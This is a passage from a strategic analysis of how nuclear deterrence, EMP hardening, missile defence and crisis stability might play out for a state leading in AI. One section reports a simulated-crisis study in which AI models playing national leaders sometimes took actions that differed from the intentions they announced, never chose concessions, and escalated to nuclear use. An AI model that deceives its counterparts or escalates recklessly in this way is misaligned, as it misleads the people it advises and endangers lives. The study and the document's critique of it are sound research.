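Data centres need constant power and cooling. Most have batteries and diesel generators, but E1 could damage the electronics that start the generators or the small industrial computers that run the cooling pumps. Without cooling, the chips would shut down automatically within minutes. That would probably save most of them, so the data centre could resume work once engineers or robots had fixed the pumps.

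Data centres can also bring down the grid that supplies them. When the voltage dips, they switch to backup power to protect their equipment. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data centres in Virginia did this simultaneously after a fault on a power line. Utility Dive's *Grid Resiliency* reports that NERC, the North American grid regulator, has since required action on such losses. The EMP Commission thought that suddenly losing 1 percent of demand could make a grid collapse, and that losing more than 10 percent very likely would.

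Robots have short internal wires, which pick up much less of the pulse than long cables do, and metal bodies can shield them further. Their chargers and radio links are more exposed. A robot that relies on a distant data centre for instructions would stop when the network failed, even if it was undamaged. Optical fibre does not pick up the pulse, but the equipment that sends and amplifies its signals needs electricity.

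The Commission's 2008 repair estimates show where delays would arise. The Commission assumed that transport, communications and the rest of the economy would be working normally.

| Repair | Time |
|---|---|
| Set up temporary communications | 1 day to 2 weeks |
| Replace insulators and small local transformers | 2–5 days, or weeks if damage is widespread |
| Repair a large transformer | 1 month |
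| Repair and test protective relays or a power plant's controls | 3 months |
| Replace a large transformer | 1–2 years, plus any backlog |

In 2008 the United States had about 2,000 transformers of the largest sizes, and the world could make fewer than 100 a year. At that rate, replacing the 49 in EPRI's worst case would take at least half a year of world production, and replacing all 2,000 would take more than 20 years.

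Most of the other delays come from a shortage of skilled workers, which robots could relieve. If 5,000 substations each needed a crew for two weeks, 500 human crews would take 20 weeks. Five thousand robot crews could finish in two weeks if they had spare parts and somewhere to recharge.

Recharging the repair robots could be the hardest part. Substation batteries last about eight hours, and most power plants need outside electricity to restart. A grid that depends on robots for repairs can't recover if those robots have no other source of power. A country relying on them would have to give repair crews their own protected generators and spread out power plants that can restart without outside electricity.

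Self-contained industrial districts would also be much less vulnerable to electromagnetic pulse than thousands of specialised plants joined by long lines. An E3 field that induces 10,500 volts across a 300 km power line induces only 350 volts across a 10 km line. Districts that generate their own electricity could disconnect from the national grid and keep working, although their solar panels and batteries would need protection from E1.

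### What protection would cost

The basic methods of protecting equipment from an electromagnetic pulse are shielded cables, surge protectors, optical fibre in place of copper, and metal enclosures around control equipment. Horton found that control buildings with metal on all six sides protected relays adequately. T&D World reports that EPRI's other methods also worked against fields of 50,000 volts per metre.

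Military experience suggests that protection adds a few percent to the cost of a new facility and considerably more to the cost of an old one. A large data centre's buildings, power and cooling cost very roughly $12 billion per gigawatt, excluding chips. At 5 percent of that, protecting the 15.7 gigawatts of AI sites in Epoch AI's database during construction would have cost about $9 billion. If adding protection later cost three times as much, the total would be about $28 billion.

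Two hundred spare transformers at $10 million each would cost another $2 billion. The leader could easily afford that, but it would have to order them years in advance or build its own factories. In 2026, President Trump moved to restrict foreign-made grid equipment, which could make the wait longer if the restrictions covered transformers.

Moving data centres underground would be more expensive but still affordable. A one-gigawatt campus might need 3 million cubic metres of space, which would cost $900 million to excavate at $300 per cubic metre, plus the cost of lining and ventilation. The campus would still have to shed a gigawatt of heat, so its cooling equipment would remain on the surface, where a warhead could destroy it. A pulse could also still enter along the power cables, so an underground site would need the same electrical protection as one on the surface.

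### Losing the satellites

Electrons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field would gradually damage the circuits of satellites in low orbit with each pass. The EMP Commission calculated how many days three types of spacecraft would last after explosions at an altitude of 200 km if they were designed to withstand twice the natural radiation they would normally receive.

| Explosion | Weather satellite at 800 km | Imaging satellite at 700 km | Space station at 322 km |
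|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilotons | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 500 kilotons | 1 day | 3 days | 4 days |
| 5 megatons | 2–3 hours | 2–3 hours | 2–3 hours |

The strength and persistence of the trapped radiation are uncertain by at least a factor of ten. Communications satellites in much higher orbits would mostly survive, though an EMP could disable the ground stations that control them.

This matters for missile defence because the orbiting interceptors in premise 1 would fly at about 300 to 500 km. After a 100-kiloton explosion, most would still work for the half hour of a missile attack but might fail within weeks. A rival with hidden warheads could fire again at that point. New interceptors would start accumulating damage as soon as they reached orbit. Since launch is a small part of an interceptor's cost, the leader could afford heavier shielding, but would have to add it before the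 war.

A single explosion would not be equally effective against the grid and satellites. Bursts nearer the equator trap radiation in a smaller volume and do more harm to satellites in low orbit, while a burst of 100 kilotons or less over the northern United States would threaten them less. A rival might therefore use one warhead against the grid and another against the satellites. The second would also ruin other countries' satellites and any the rival still had.

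### Radiation, people and robots

Ionising radiation damages living tissue at much lower doses than it damages machines. The doses below are in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. For fallout, one rad roughly equals one roentgen.

| | Approximate dose that kills or disables (rads) |
|---|---|
| Person | 450 (kills about half) |
| Ordinary electronics | 5,000–50,000 |
| Robot designed for a damaged reactor at Fukushima | 100,000 |
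| Satellite electronics hardened for a high elliptical orbit | 325,000 |

Robots have worked in radioactive areas of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant since the 2011 disaster there. That April the plant's operator, TEPCO, sent in PackBots, American military robots not designed for reactor accidents, which measured radiation where people could not safely stay. In October TEPCO lost another robot, Quince, after its communication cable failed. In February 2017 operators withdrew a cleaning robot when its camera began to fail after about two hours beneath a damaged reactor. A week later a second robot got stuck on debris there. In November 2024, after another camera failure had delayed the work, TEPCO retrieved its first sample of melted fuel, which weighed less than a gram.

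Fallout would damage robots much less than the radiation inside a melted reactor. Under the decay formula for fallout, the total dose from one hour after the explosion onwards is at most five times the hourly rate at that time. If that rate is 1,000 roentgens per hour, a person in the open would die, but a robot could stay there permanently and receive no more than 5,000 roentgens. Even if the rate starts at 5,000 roentgens per hour, a robot that arrived after two weeks would receive less than 8,000 roentgens in total. Slightly better electronics or a little shielding around the camera would be enough to withstand these doses.

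The AI leader could therefore use robots to repair power lines and restart factories in areas closed to people for weeks or months. The robots would pick up radioactive dust, so other machines would have to service them. Judging by Fukushima, rubble and broken communications would stop many robots before radiation did.

### Hardening that nobody can fully test

Automation removes some of the grid's old safeguards. In 2008 electromechanical relays provided about half of the grid's protection, but their share was falling, and fewer operators knew how to restore power without computers. A country in which machines did nearly everything would have even fewer of these safeguards. But it would also have many more repair crews, and in a fast-growing economy most equipment would be new, so protection could be built in from the start. Automation would probably make a country less vulnerable if its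 government insisted on that protection, and more vulnerable if companies left it out to build faster.

The government would still struggle to find out whether the protection worked. Engineers can put a robot or a relay in a simulator, but the EMP Commission considered it infeasible to test an entire modern power plant. If 300 identical controllers passed a test without a failure, engineers could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent would fail in the same conditions. Yet losing 1 percent of the controllers might be enough to bring down the grid, and the real conditions would differ from the test.

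Standard designs would make testing cheaper, because engineers could study one type of robot instead of hundreds, but one overlooked weakness could then disable millions of machines at once. AI could search for such weaknesses in simulations of the whole economy, but those simulations could be checked only against the 1962 explosions, solar storms and laboratory tests. The leader could also rehearse the recovery by cutting off power to one region and having its robots restart it, but the engineers would have to guess which machines a real pulse would break.

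## Limited strikes and the credibility of riding one out

A rival could respond to the AI leader's demands by firing only one or two of its remaining warheads, perhaps at a remote air base, and threatening to fire more unless the leader backed down. Strategists call a planned strike of this kind a limited nuclear option.

A leader whose country has good shelters and defences might reply that it would ride out the strike, absorbing the damage and carrying on with its demands. A rival that believed this would gain little by firing and might give in without a war. Premises 6 and 7 therefore depend partly on whether anyone would believe the claim.

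### How small strikes entered American war plans

In January 1969, President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger received their first briefing on the American nuclear war plan, which offered five kinds of attack, all enormous. Four years later the smallest still used 2,500 warheads, according to a review published by the Office of the Historian. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) recounts that Kissinger called this the "horror strategy". He and Nixon doubted that any opponent would believe a threat to carry it out over a crisis in Europe or the Middle East.

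In January 1974 Nixon signed NSDM-242, which provided for smaller nuclear attacks and also made Soviet recovery a target. The smaller attacks were to hold some vital targets "hostage to subsequent destruction" and give the enemy chances to reconsider, as quoted in the Alexander Hamilton Society's *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options*. Defence secretary James Schlesinger explained the policy in public, and it became known as the Schlesinger doctrine.

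In his report to Congress that March, which appears in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger’s Limited Nuclear Options* (2006), Schlesinger argued that a president needed choices other than "suicide or surrender". If the Soviet Union hit a few American bases, the United States would hit a few targets in return but hold back the weapons that could destroy Soviet cities, so that Soviet leaders still had a reason to spare American ones. According to the Defense Department's *Funding the Schlesinger Doctrine*, he later recalled that starting with Soviet cities was not a plausible threat because it would bring an attack on American cities.

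Several officials doubted that a nuclear war would stay small. General John Meyer, who commanded America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, did not think the Soviets would regard an attack by more than a few missiles as limited, particularly during a crisis. William Colby, the director of the CIA, warned that they might misread what was happening and escalate. According to a CIA study in August 1974, the Soviets were more likely to plan limited strikes in Europe or against China than against the United States. Burr also notes that an earlier Pentagon study found that American command centres were not survivable and capable enough to conduct a limited nuclear war.

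The United States also lacked protection for its own people. A Carter-era memorandum published by the National Security Archive concluded that the country had a doctrine for limited nuclear war and could choose the targets, but seemed to lack some of the defences that would make the doctrine practical. A country leading in AI would be trying to build those defences.

### How 25,000 casualties became millions of deaths

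Schlesinger's argument assumed that an attack on military targets could leave most civilians unharmed. At a Senate hearing on 4 March 1974, he said he had in mind 15,000, 20,000 or 25,000 casualties. Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel note in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (1986) that he never explained where these numbers came from. When senators pressed him, the Pentagon produced calculations for attacks on the 1,054 US missile silos, then revised them after a review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

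| Date of estimate | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 1974 | Unspecified limited attack on military targets | 15,000–25,000 casualties |
| September 1974 | One 1-megaton warhead on each silo | 800,000 deaths |
| July 1975 | Two 550-kiloton warheads on each silo | About 4–5.6 million deaths |
| July 1975 | Two 3-megaton warheads on each silo | 18.3 to about 20 million deaths |
| July 1975 | Silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | 3.2–16.3 million deaths |

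Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War*, by the physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel, explains why the estimates rose. Drell had served on the review panel, which complained that the attack in the September calculation did not seem designed to destroy as many American missiles and bombers as possible. An attacker with that aim would use more or larger warheads, and might explode them at ground level, where they could be aimed less precisely. Ground explosions could cause four times as many fallout deaths as explosions in the air.

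The panel also questioned the Pentagon's assumption that city dwellers knew where their shelters were and would find 30 days of supplies inside. Halving the assumed protection raised estimated deaths by more than 50 percent. The weather had an even larger effect, and one modeled attack killed three times as many people with typical March winds as with typical June winds.

The revised figures undermined the idea of a limited attack on missile silos. In one version, two 550-kiloton warheads per silo would have killed 5.6 million people and destroyed only 42 percent of the silos. Two 3-megaton warheads per silo would have destroyed 80 percent, but killed 18.3 million people and still left the United States with more than 200 land-based missiles. Daugherty and colleagues later estimated that an attack with almost 3,000 warheads on more than 1,200 nuclear targets would kill 13 to 34 million people.

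A strike meant only to frighten could be much smaller. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976) reprints a 1975 Pentagon estimate that an attack on five bases for heavy transport aircraft, with one 200-kiloton warhead on each, would kill about 70,000 people. A rival that had lost most of its arsenal would have little reason to attack a thousand silos, so the smaller strike is closer to what an AI leader might have to ride out.

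The episode also suggests that a government may underestimate its own losses when low estimates support a policy it wants. Schlesinger wanted limited options, and his first figures made them look much safer than the later ones did. Officials in a country leading in AI would have similar reasons to choose favourable assumptions about shelters and interceptors.

### The arithmetic of standing firm

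The earlier comparison between a leader's possible gain and its expected loss, p × L, also applies to a state deciding whether to yield in a crisis. What it gains by standing firm is avoiding C, the cost of yielding, so it does better on average by standing firm if the chance of war is low enough that

p < C/L

The highest risk of war worth running, often called the critical risk, is C/L, the loss from yielding divided by the loss from war. If a leader rates the loss from yielding at 5 and the loss from war at 100, the state should tolerate a risk of up to 5 percent. If shelters and defences cut the loss from war to 20, the tolerable risk rises to 25 percent.

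This could change which side wins. Suppose the rival would lose 20 by yielding and 100 in a war, so it would accept up to a 20 percent risk of war. The table shows which side would give way first as that risk grew.

| Situation | Risk the AI leader tolerates | Risk the rival tolerates | Who gives way first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader has no special protection | 5/100 = 5% | 20/100 = 20% | AI leader |
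| Protection cuts the leader's loss to 20 | 5/20 = 25% | 20/100 = 20% | Rival |
| The leader sees a one-in-ten chance that its protection fails completely | 5/28 = 18% | 20/100 = 20% | AI leader |
| The rival expects further demands if it yields | 5/20 = 25% | 50/100 = 50% | AI leader |

In the third row, the leader loses 20 if its protection works and 100 if it fails, for an expected loss of 28. In this example, a failure chance of just over 6 percent is enough to cancel the leader's advantage, and nobody could rule that out for defences that had never faced a real attack. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani asks whether a president would accept without question an AI system's claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A president would have the same reason to doubt an AI system's forecast that only a few warheads would get through.

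The formula also treats each state as a single person. A president can order a nuclear launch alone, but standing firm through weeks of crisis takes cooperation from generals, legislators and allies. If three people whose support was needed put the loss from yielding at 5, 3 and 1, and each put the loss they risked by standing firm at 20, they would tolerate risks of 25, 15 and 5 percent. If any of them could force a retreat, the government would tolerate only 5 percent. An autocrat who expected to be overthrown after yielding might accept a much higher risk than the country's citizens would.

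In the last row, the rival's resolve is no longer fixed. Once the leader was well protected, the rival might see a demand over one island as the first in a series that would eventually threaten its own government. It would then stand to lose more than the island by yielding. The leader could add to this fear by using its new advantage to demand more.

Even when protection helps the leader win, it can make war more likely. If neither side knew the other's limit and the risk of war rose until one gave way, the unprotected leader would retreat at 5 percent. With protection, it would hold out until the rival retreated at 20 percent. The leader's expected loss from war would hardly change, going from 5 (5 percent of 100) to 4 (20 percent of 20), but the rival's would quadruple from 5 to 20.

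### Whether survival makes threats believable

Herman Kahn argued that a country able to survive a nuclear war could make threats that others would take seriously. Testifying to Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production in 1976, he imagined two governments that agree their quarrel is not worth a nuclear war, but each tells the other that "one of us has to be reasonable—and it isn't going to be me." Kahn said the side that believes its defences are better has an advantage in such an argument, even if it is wrong, because its opponent would suffer almost as much from a war that began through a mistaken belief. He expected apparent strength to impress allies and neutral countries even more.

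Colin Gray and Keith Payne made a similar case in their 1980 *Foreign Policy* article "Victory Is Possible". The United States had promised to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend its allies, but Gray and Payne thought a president who could not protect Americans would be too frightened to keep that promise. They proposed combining strikes on Soviet forces with missile defences and civil defence, which they thought could hold American deaths to about 20 million. The figure appalled critics, but their argument would be much stronger for a country leading in AI if it could reduce the toll to hundreds of thousands.

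Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, told the same committee that if only the Soviet Union had protected its population, it could strike American forces and hold the American population hostage to deter a reply. In the AI case, the leader could shelter its own people, attack some of the rival's forces, and threaten to strike the rival's cities if the rival retaliated.

Kahn and two colleagues also suggested that an arms race during a crisis, which they called "mobilization warfare", could decide the outcome without any fighting. Both governments would be too frightened to fight with the forces they had, so each would rush to build more. Whichever did so more effectively over six months to two years could dominate the next round of diplomacy. Their main example was the Korean War, when Congress raised authorised military spending from about $16 billion to $60 billion within a year.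 Automated factories that doubled their output every year would suit this strategy well, but the rival might attack before the build-up was complete.

### Resolve and shared risk

The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling argued that nobody believes a government that threatens to deliberately start a war that would destroy it. But the government can still threaten to do something that might get out of hand, such as putting forces on alert or firing a single weapon. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Both sides face the danger, and the side willing to bear more of it wins. On this view, a limited strike matters mainly because it raises the shared risk of a larger war, and less because of what it destroys.

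The political scientist Robert Jervis concluded that nuclear superiority brings little advantage when each side can still destroy the other. Sam Winter-Levy applies this reasoning to AI in the 80,000 Hours interview. He says contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", including which side cares more about the outcome. A state defending its own territory would usually care more than the state making demands on it.

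Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into mathematical models in which states compete by running greater and greater risks. He found that when neither side is sure of the other's resolve, the more resolute one does not always win. A determined state that leads in AI might therefore back down because it overestimated its rival's resolve.

The Cuban missile crisis is the most familiar test of whether nuclear superiority gives a state leverage, and both sides of that debate cite it. The United States had many times as many long-range nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba. But Robert McNamara, McGeorge Bundy and four other former officials wrote twenty years later that the crisis had shown how little nuclear superiority mattered. Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, so the stronger side made a concession too.

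Both camps can accept the same formula. Kahn, Gray and Payne emphasise that protection lowers L. Schelling, Jervis and Powell give reasons to think protection will not lower L enough while a much worse outcome remains possible, because neither side fully controls how a nuclear war develops. Their objection is strongest when the rival has hundreds of warheads left. If the rival had only five, they would kill about 1.5 million people if the leader's defences and shelters failed completely, at the 300,000 per warhead assumed earlier. That worst case would be bad, but the leader's government could put a limit on it.

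### Why a rival might not stop at a few warheads

The rival would have a strong reason to keep its first retaliatory strike small. The leader could still destroy the rival's cities, and a rival that had fired all its weapons would have nothing left to deter that. A small strike would show that the rival was willing to use nuclear weapons and leave the leader with something to lose.

Good missile defences would make such restraint harder. If each warhead had an independent 50 percent chance of being intercepted, the rival would need to fire five to be at least 95 percent sure that at least one got through. At 90 percent it would need 29, and at 99 percent it would need 299. Meyer doubted that Moscow would regard more than a few missiles as a limited attack, and an AI leader that saw 29 warheads approaching would probably reach the same conclusion. The rival could announce that it was aiming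 all of them at one base, but the leader would have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. Firing 29 warheads would also use up nearly three-quarters of an arsenal of 40.

The rival might do better to attack something the defences did not cover, such as an overseas base, a ship or an ally's territory. It could also explode one warhead high above the leader's country to damage the grid without immediately killing many people. Being able to ride out a strike at home would not help much if the rival attacked the leader's allies instead.

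If the leader claims it would ride out a small strike, the rival could also respond by threatening a larger one. In the earlier example, an attack by 40 warheads killed an average of 600,000 people even with defences and shelters. A leader prepared to lose an air base might not be prepared to accept that many deaths. If it would back down when the rival threatened to fire all 40, being able to survive the first four would gain it very little.

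The credibility of the larger threat would depend on what the leader demanded. Schlesinger thought it implausible that the United States would sacrifice its cities over a minor attack, and it would also be implausible for a rival to do so over fishing rights. If the leader demanded territory or the end of the rival's government, the rival might feel it had little left to protect by holding back. Damage limitation would therefore give the leader more leverage over matters the rival cared little about than over the vital interests that nuclear weapons now protect.

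William Foster, a former director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought a limited nuclear war would pressure each side to escalate rather than accept defeat. He also warned the Joint Committee on Defense Production that belief in limited war made nuclear war seem less unacceptable, and so more likely. Drell and von Hippel wrote in Scientific American that one side alone could not keep a war limited, because every participant would have to cooperate.

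A weaker state might try to make its larger threat more believable by giving up some control over it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that people controlled the launch, while others read that a computer would launch automatically if its sensors detected intervention.

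Automation made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. It made members of parliament nine points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. These effects are modest, and answering a survey is very different from deciding in a crisis. But they suggest that a rival could partly offset the leader's greater tolerance for risk by making its own retaliation harder to stop, which would also increase the danger of an accident.

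### Claims that nobody can check

A leader would gain by exaggerating how well it could survive, and the rival would gain by pretending not to believe it. Neither could settle the question with a test. The leader could invite foreign officers to watch its interceptors hit targets and its citizens file into tunnels, but that would not show how the system would handle unfamiliar decoys. Revealing how the system told decoys from warheads would help the rival defeat it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a similar problem with automated launch systems, where a state is unlikely to show an enemy the source code because the enemy might find a weakness in it.

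If the rival was uncertain, it might test the claim by making the crisis slightly more dangerous. Return to the rival that would lose 20 by yielding and 100 in a war, and suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the leader is bluffing. A bluffing leader would back down at a risk of 5 percent, while a well-protected one would not. If the rival yields immediately, it loses 20. If it first raises the risk to 5 percent, and yields only if the leader does not, it loses an average of

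0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 20 = 14.5

so the test is worth making. With these numbers, the rival would yield without a test only if it was at least 79 percent sure that the protection was real. A leader whose protection did work could still face a one-in-twenty chance of nuclear war because it had no way to prove it.

Heavy spending would help persuade the rival, since few governments would build thousands of kilometres of tunnels just to bluff. But it would show only that the leader had tried to protect itself. As Kahn pointed out, a mistaken belief can frighten an opponent, so the rival might yield to a government that was sincerely overconfident. Relying on this would be dangerous, because an overconfident leader would also be more likely to start a war that its defences could not handle.

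### Simulated crises between AI models

Leaders on both sides might ask AI systems for advice in such a contest. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London (not the Keith Payne who wrote with Gray) tested how three AI models behaved when they played the leaders themselves. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

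The models led two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

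Nuclear threats rarely worked. Payne could see how opponents responded to 268 actions at or above the level of nuclear signalling. They de-escalated after 25 percent of these actions, and after only 18 percent of those at the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two severe attacks by GPT-5.2 into it.

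Having more nuclear weapons did not decide the games either. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear force but lost every time to the other two models, which had learned that it would hold back. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won 75 percent of its games, because it became willing to escalate as defeat approached. In one game with a deadline, Gemini predicted that its "95% nuclear superiority" would deter GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 then launched a large nuclear attack, which an accident turned into all-out war.

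That game illustrates what could go wrong for an AI leader, whose advisers might also assume that superior forces would frighten a desperate opponent. More generally, the results fit Schelling and Jervis better than Kahn, since willingness to take risks mattered more than the size of the arsenal. They also suggest that the same model's advice could be cautious in an open-ended crisis and reckless just before an ultimatum expired.

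The experiment is much weaker evidence of how human leaders would behave. The models had no families or cities to lose, and nobody played the same games with human teams. Every game produced a winner, which may have made concessions look like defeat, whereas real governments can often settle for a compromise. The 25 percent figure does not show how often opponents would have de-escalated without a nuclear threat. The simulation also did not test missile defences or shelters, so it cannot show whether a model would take greater risks if it expected fewer deaths.

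An adviser also has a different job from a head of state. A president could ask a model to list ways to end the crisis, reject its recommendation or consult several models that disagreed. But if the models never proposed a concession, leaders who relied on them might overlook the kind of option that had ended earlier crises, such as Kennedy's promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. A government could check for this before a crisis by giving its advisory models the same dispute from both sides, with and without a deadline, and seeing whether any recommended a compromise.

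## Crisis stability and launch on warning

Premise 7 is that the rival yields once its retaliation can no longer do enough harm, and does not fire its weapons early. Whether it fires early depends largely on crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. Glasser's *Nuclear pre-emption and crisis stability, 1985-1990* describes the opposite, crisis instability, as the existence of incentives to strike first.

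Those incentives can arise even when both governments want peace. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling imagined a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar just left, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He thought a nuclear-armed state might start a war out of "the fear of being a poor second for not going first".

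Let C₁ be what a war costs a state that strikes first, C₂ what it costs a state that the enemy hits first, and q the chance that the enemy will attack if the state waits. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. Striking first then costs less on average when

q > C₁/C₂

If a war would do a state the same damage whether it struck first or second, the ratio of the two is 1 and neither side gains by striking first. If striking first would halve the damage, a state does better to strike as soon as it thinks an attack is more likely than not.

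### An index of first-strike stability

Glenn Kent, who led the Pentagon's 1964 damage-limiting study, returned to this problem at RAND in the 1980s. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) set aside the panic and misjudgement of a real crisis and asked only whether the two sides' forces gave either a reason to strike first. They found that cutting the number of weapons does little for stability by itself, because weapon types and basing matter more.

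Kent and David Thaler reduced these incentives to a single number in *First-Strike Stability* (1989). They defined the cost of a war to side A as

C = D_A + λ(1 − D_B)

where D_A is the share of what A values that the war destroys, D_B is the same for its enemy, and λ measures how much A minds leaving the enemy undamaged. They set λ at 0.3. The index multiplies C₁/C₂ for one side by C₁/C₂ for the other. It is 1 when neither side gains by going first, and close to 0 when at least one side could avoid nearly all the cost by doing so.

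Suppose the rival has 400 warheads and would have 40 left after a first strike by the AI leader. The leader would lose 30 percent of what it values if 40 warheads reached it, and 70 percent if 360 or more did. The rival would lose 80 percent in any war.

| The leader's protection | Warheads arriving if the leader strikes first | Warheads arriving if the rival strikes first | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|
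| None | 40 | 400 | 0.42 |
| Interceptors that can stop 40 warheads | 0 | 360 | 0.06 |
| Interceptors that can stop 400 warheads | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shelters and dispersal that halve the damage | 40 | 400 | 0.48 |

With interceptors for 40 warheads, the leader loses 0.06 in a war if it strikes first and 0.76 if it does not. It would therefore do better to strike if it saw more than an 8 percent chance that the rival was about to attack. Without the interceptors, that threshold was 47 percent. The rival can make the same calculation and may conclude that the leader is likely to attack over a small scare. That makes the rival more inclined to strike first, which gives the leader more reason to fear an attack. In an earlier study, Kent called the leader's position "conditional survival" because the country survives only if it attacks.

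Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide missile defences, built in competition with the other side's missiles, generally erode stability. Stability was lowest in the middle of their chart, where American defences could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 Soviet warheads and Soviet defences could stop about 2,000 to 5,000 American ones. Kent later recalled that a senior official in the American missile defence programme, when shown the chart, pointed to a spot near the least stable part as the level of defence he wanted.

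Having enough interceptors for all 400 warheads gives a perfect score on the index, even though it leaves the rival helpless, because the index compares striking first only with striking second and not with peace. A leader that could attack at any time without risk would have no reason to hurry. But the AI leader will need time to build such a defence, and until it is complete, its interceptors will be able to stop a weakened retaliation but not a full attack.

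Shelters and dispersed industry look safer by this measure, because they reduce the damage whichever side strikes first. A leader worried about crisis stability might therefore start by building shelters and dispersing industry, before it builds many interceptors. This advantage shrinks if people cannot reach the shelters during a surprise attack, since a leader that strikes first can fill them beforehand. Shelters also make any war less damaging for the leader, which could make it bolder in ways the index does not measure.

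Uncertainty about who will strike first can restrain both sides. *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan 2001), a study from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, modelled two equal opponents, each with 500 vulnerable missiles carrying five warheads apiece and 250 survivable missiles carrying two. The model assigned a loss of 0.33 to striking first, 0.74 to being struck first, and 0.38 to doing nothing, because a hostile state counts an undamaged enemy as a loss. A state certain of going first would attack. With even odds, it would face an average loss of about 0.54 and hold back. It would attack only if its chance of going first was above 88 percent.

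An AI leader that could watch the rival's missiles continuously and read its military traffic might well think its chance was that high. Canavan also found that a strong state has an incentive to strike a weak one when it can, and that the weak state has an incentive to strike first if it has to. At intermediate force levels these incentives deter both sides, but the strong state's incentive to strike grows when the weak state has very few weapons.

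### Launching before the warheads land

A state whose missiles might not survive an attack can try to launch them while the enemy's warheads are still in flight. This is called launch on warning, though American officials usually call it launch under attack. Satellites detect the enemy's launch first, and radars pick up the missiles some minutes later, when they come over the horizon. Officers then judge whether the signals are real and contact the leader, who decides whether to launch. If the leader gives the order, crews must receive it and fire before the warheads arrive.

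If the warning takes four minutes, reaching and briefing the leader takes three, and sending the order and getting the missiles clear of their silos takes five, a land-based missile that flies for 30 minutes leaves the leader 18 minutes to decide. Pimpale points out that a submarine-launched missile on a low, fast path could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes. Its warheads would then land before the crews could fire, even if the leader decided instantly. A real decision would probably get less than 18 minutes. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

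A leader can instead ride out the attack and retaliate after the warheads have exploded. Nobody is likely to mistake a nuclear explosion for a computer fault, and the leader can take hours or days to decide how to respond. But the state can't retaliate with any weapons the attack destroys.

The leader's interceptors make that drawback much worse. In the example above, a rival that waits has 40 warheads left. If the leader has no defences, all 40 arrive, and the rival may decide that is enough to deter an attack. If the leader can stop 40, none arrive. But if the rival launches even half of its 400 warheads on warning, 160 get past the interceptors. A government that had been content to wait would then have a strong reason to launch on warning.

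### American, Russian and Chinese postures

The United States keeps about 400 land-based missiles in silos, nearly all of them ready to fire within minutes of an order. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review stated that the country could launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so. The United States can wait because much of its force is on submarines at sea.

Russia depends more on land-based missiles. The doctrine that President Putin approved in November 2024 allows nuclear use when Russia has reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for its territory or an ally's. It also allows nuclear use when Russia has reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross its border, so a large non-nuclear attack could qualify. Russia's warning network has had serious gaps. For most of 2015 it had no working early-warning satellites,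 so its leaders depended on radars, which detect attacks later than satellites do.

China long planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating, in keeping with its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military describes a move towards an "early-warning counterstrike", in which China would fire back before the first enemy warhead exploded. According to the report, Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground radars can then check the detection. China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would need to do in such a counterstrike.

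China has not said it has adopted launch on warning. If it stores most of its warheads apart from their missiles, as the Federation of American Scientists believes, only part of its force could respond in time. But its silos, satellites and drills would let Beijing move to a faster posture in a crisis, perhaps without Washington noticing.

### Four false alarms

Both Cold War powers had warning systems that reported attacks when there were none.

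| Date | What failed | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A simulated Soviet attack from a training program appeared on live American displays | Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty computer chip put changing numbers of Soviet missiles on American displays | Displays at different command posts disagreed, and the sensors showed nothing |
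| 26 September 1983 | A Soviet satellite system took sunlight on high clouds for the launch of five American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm |
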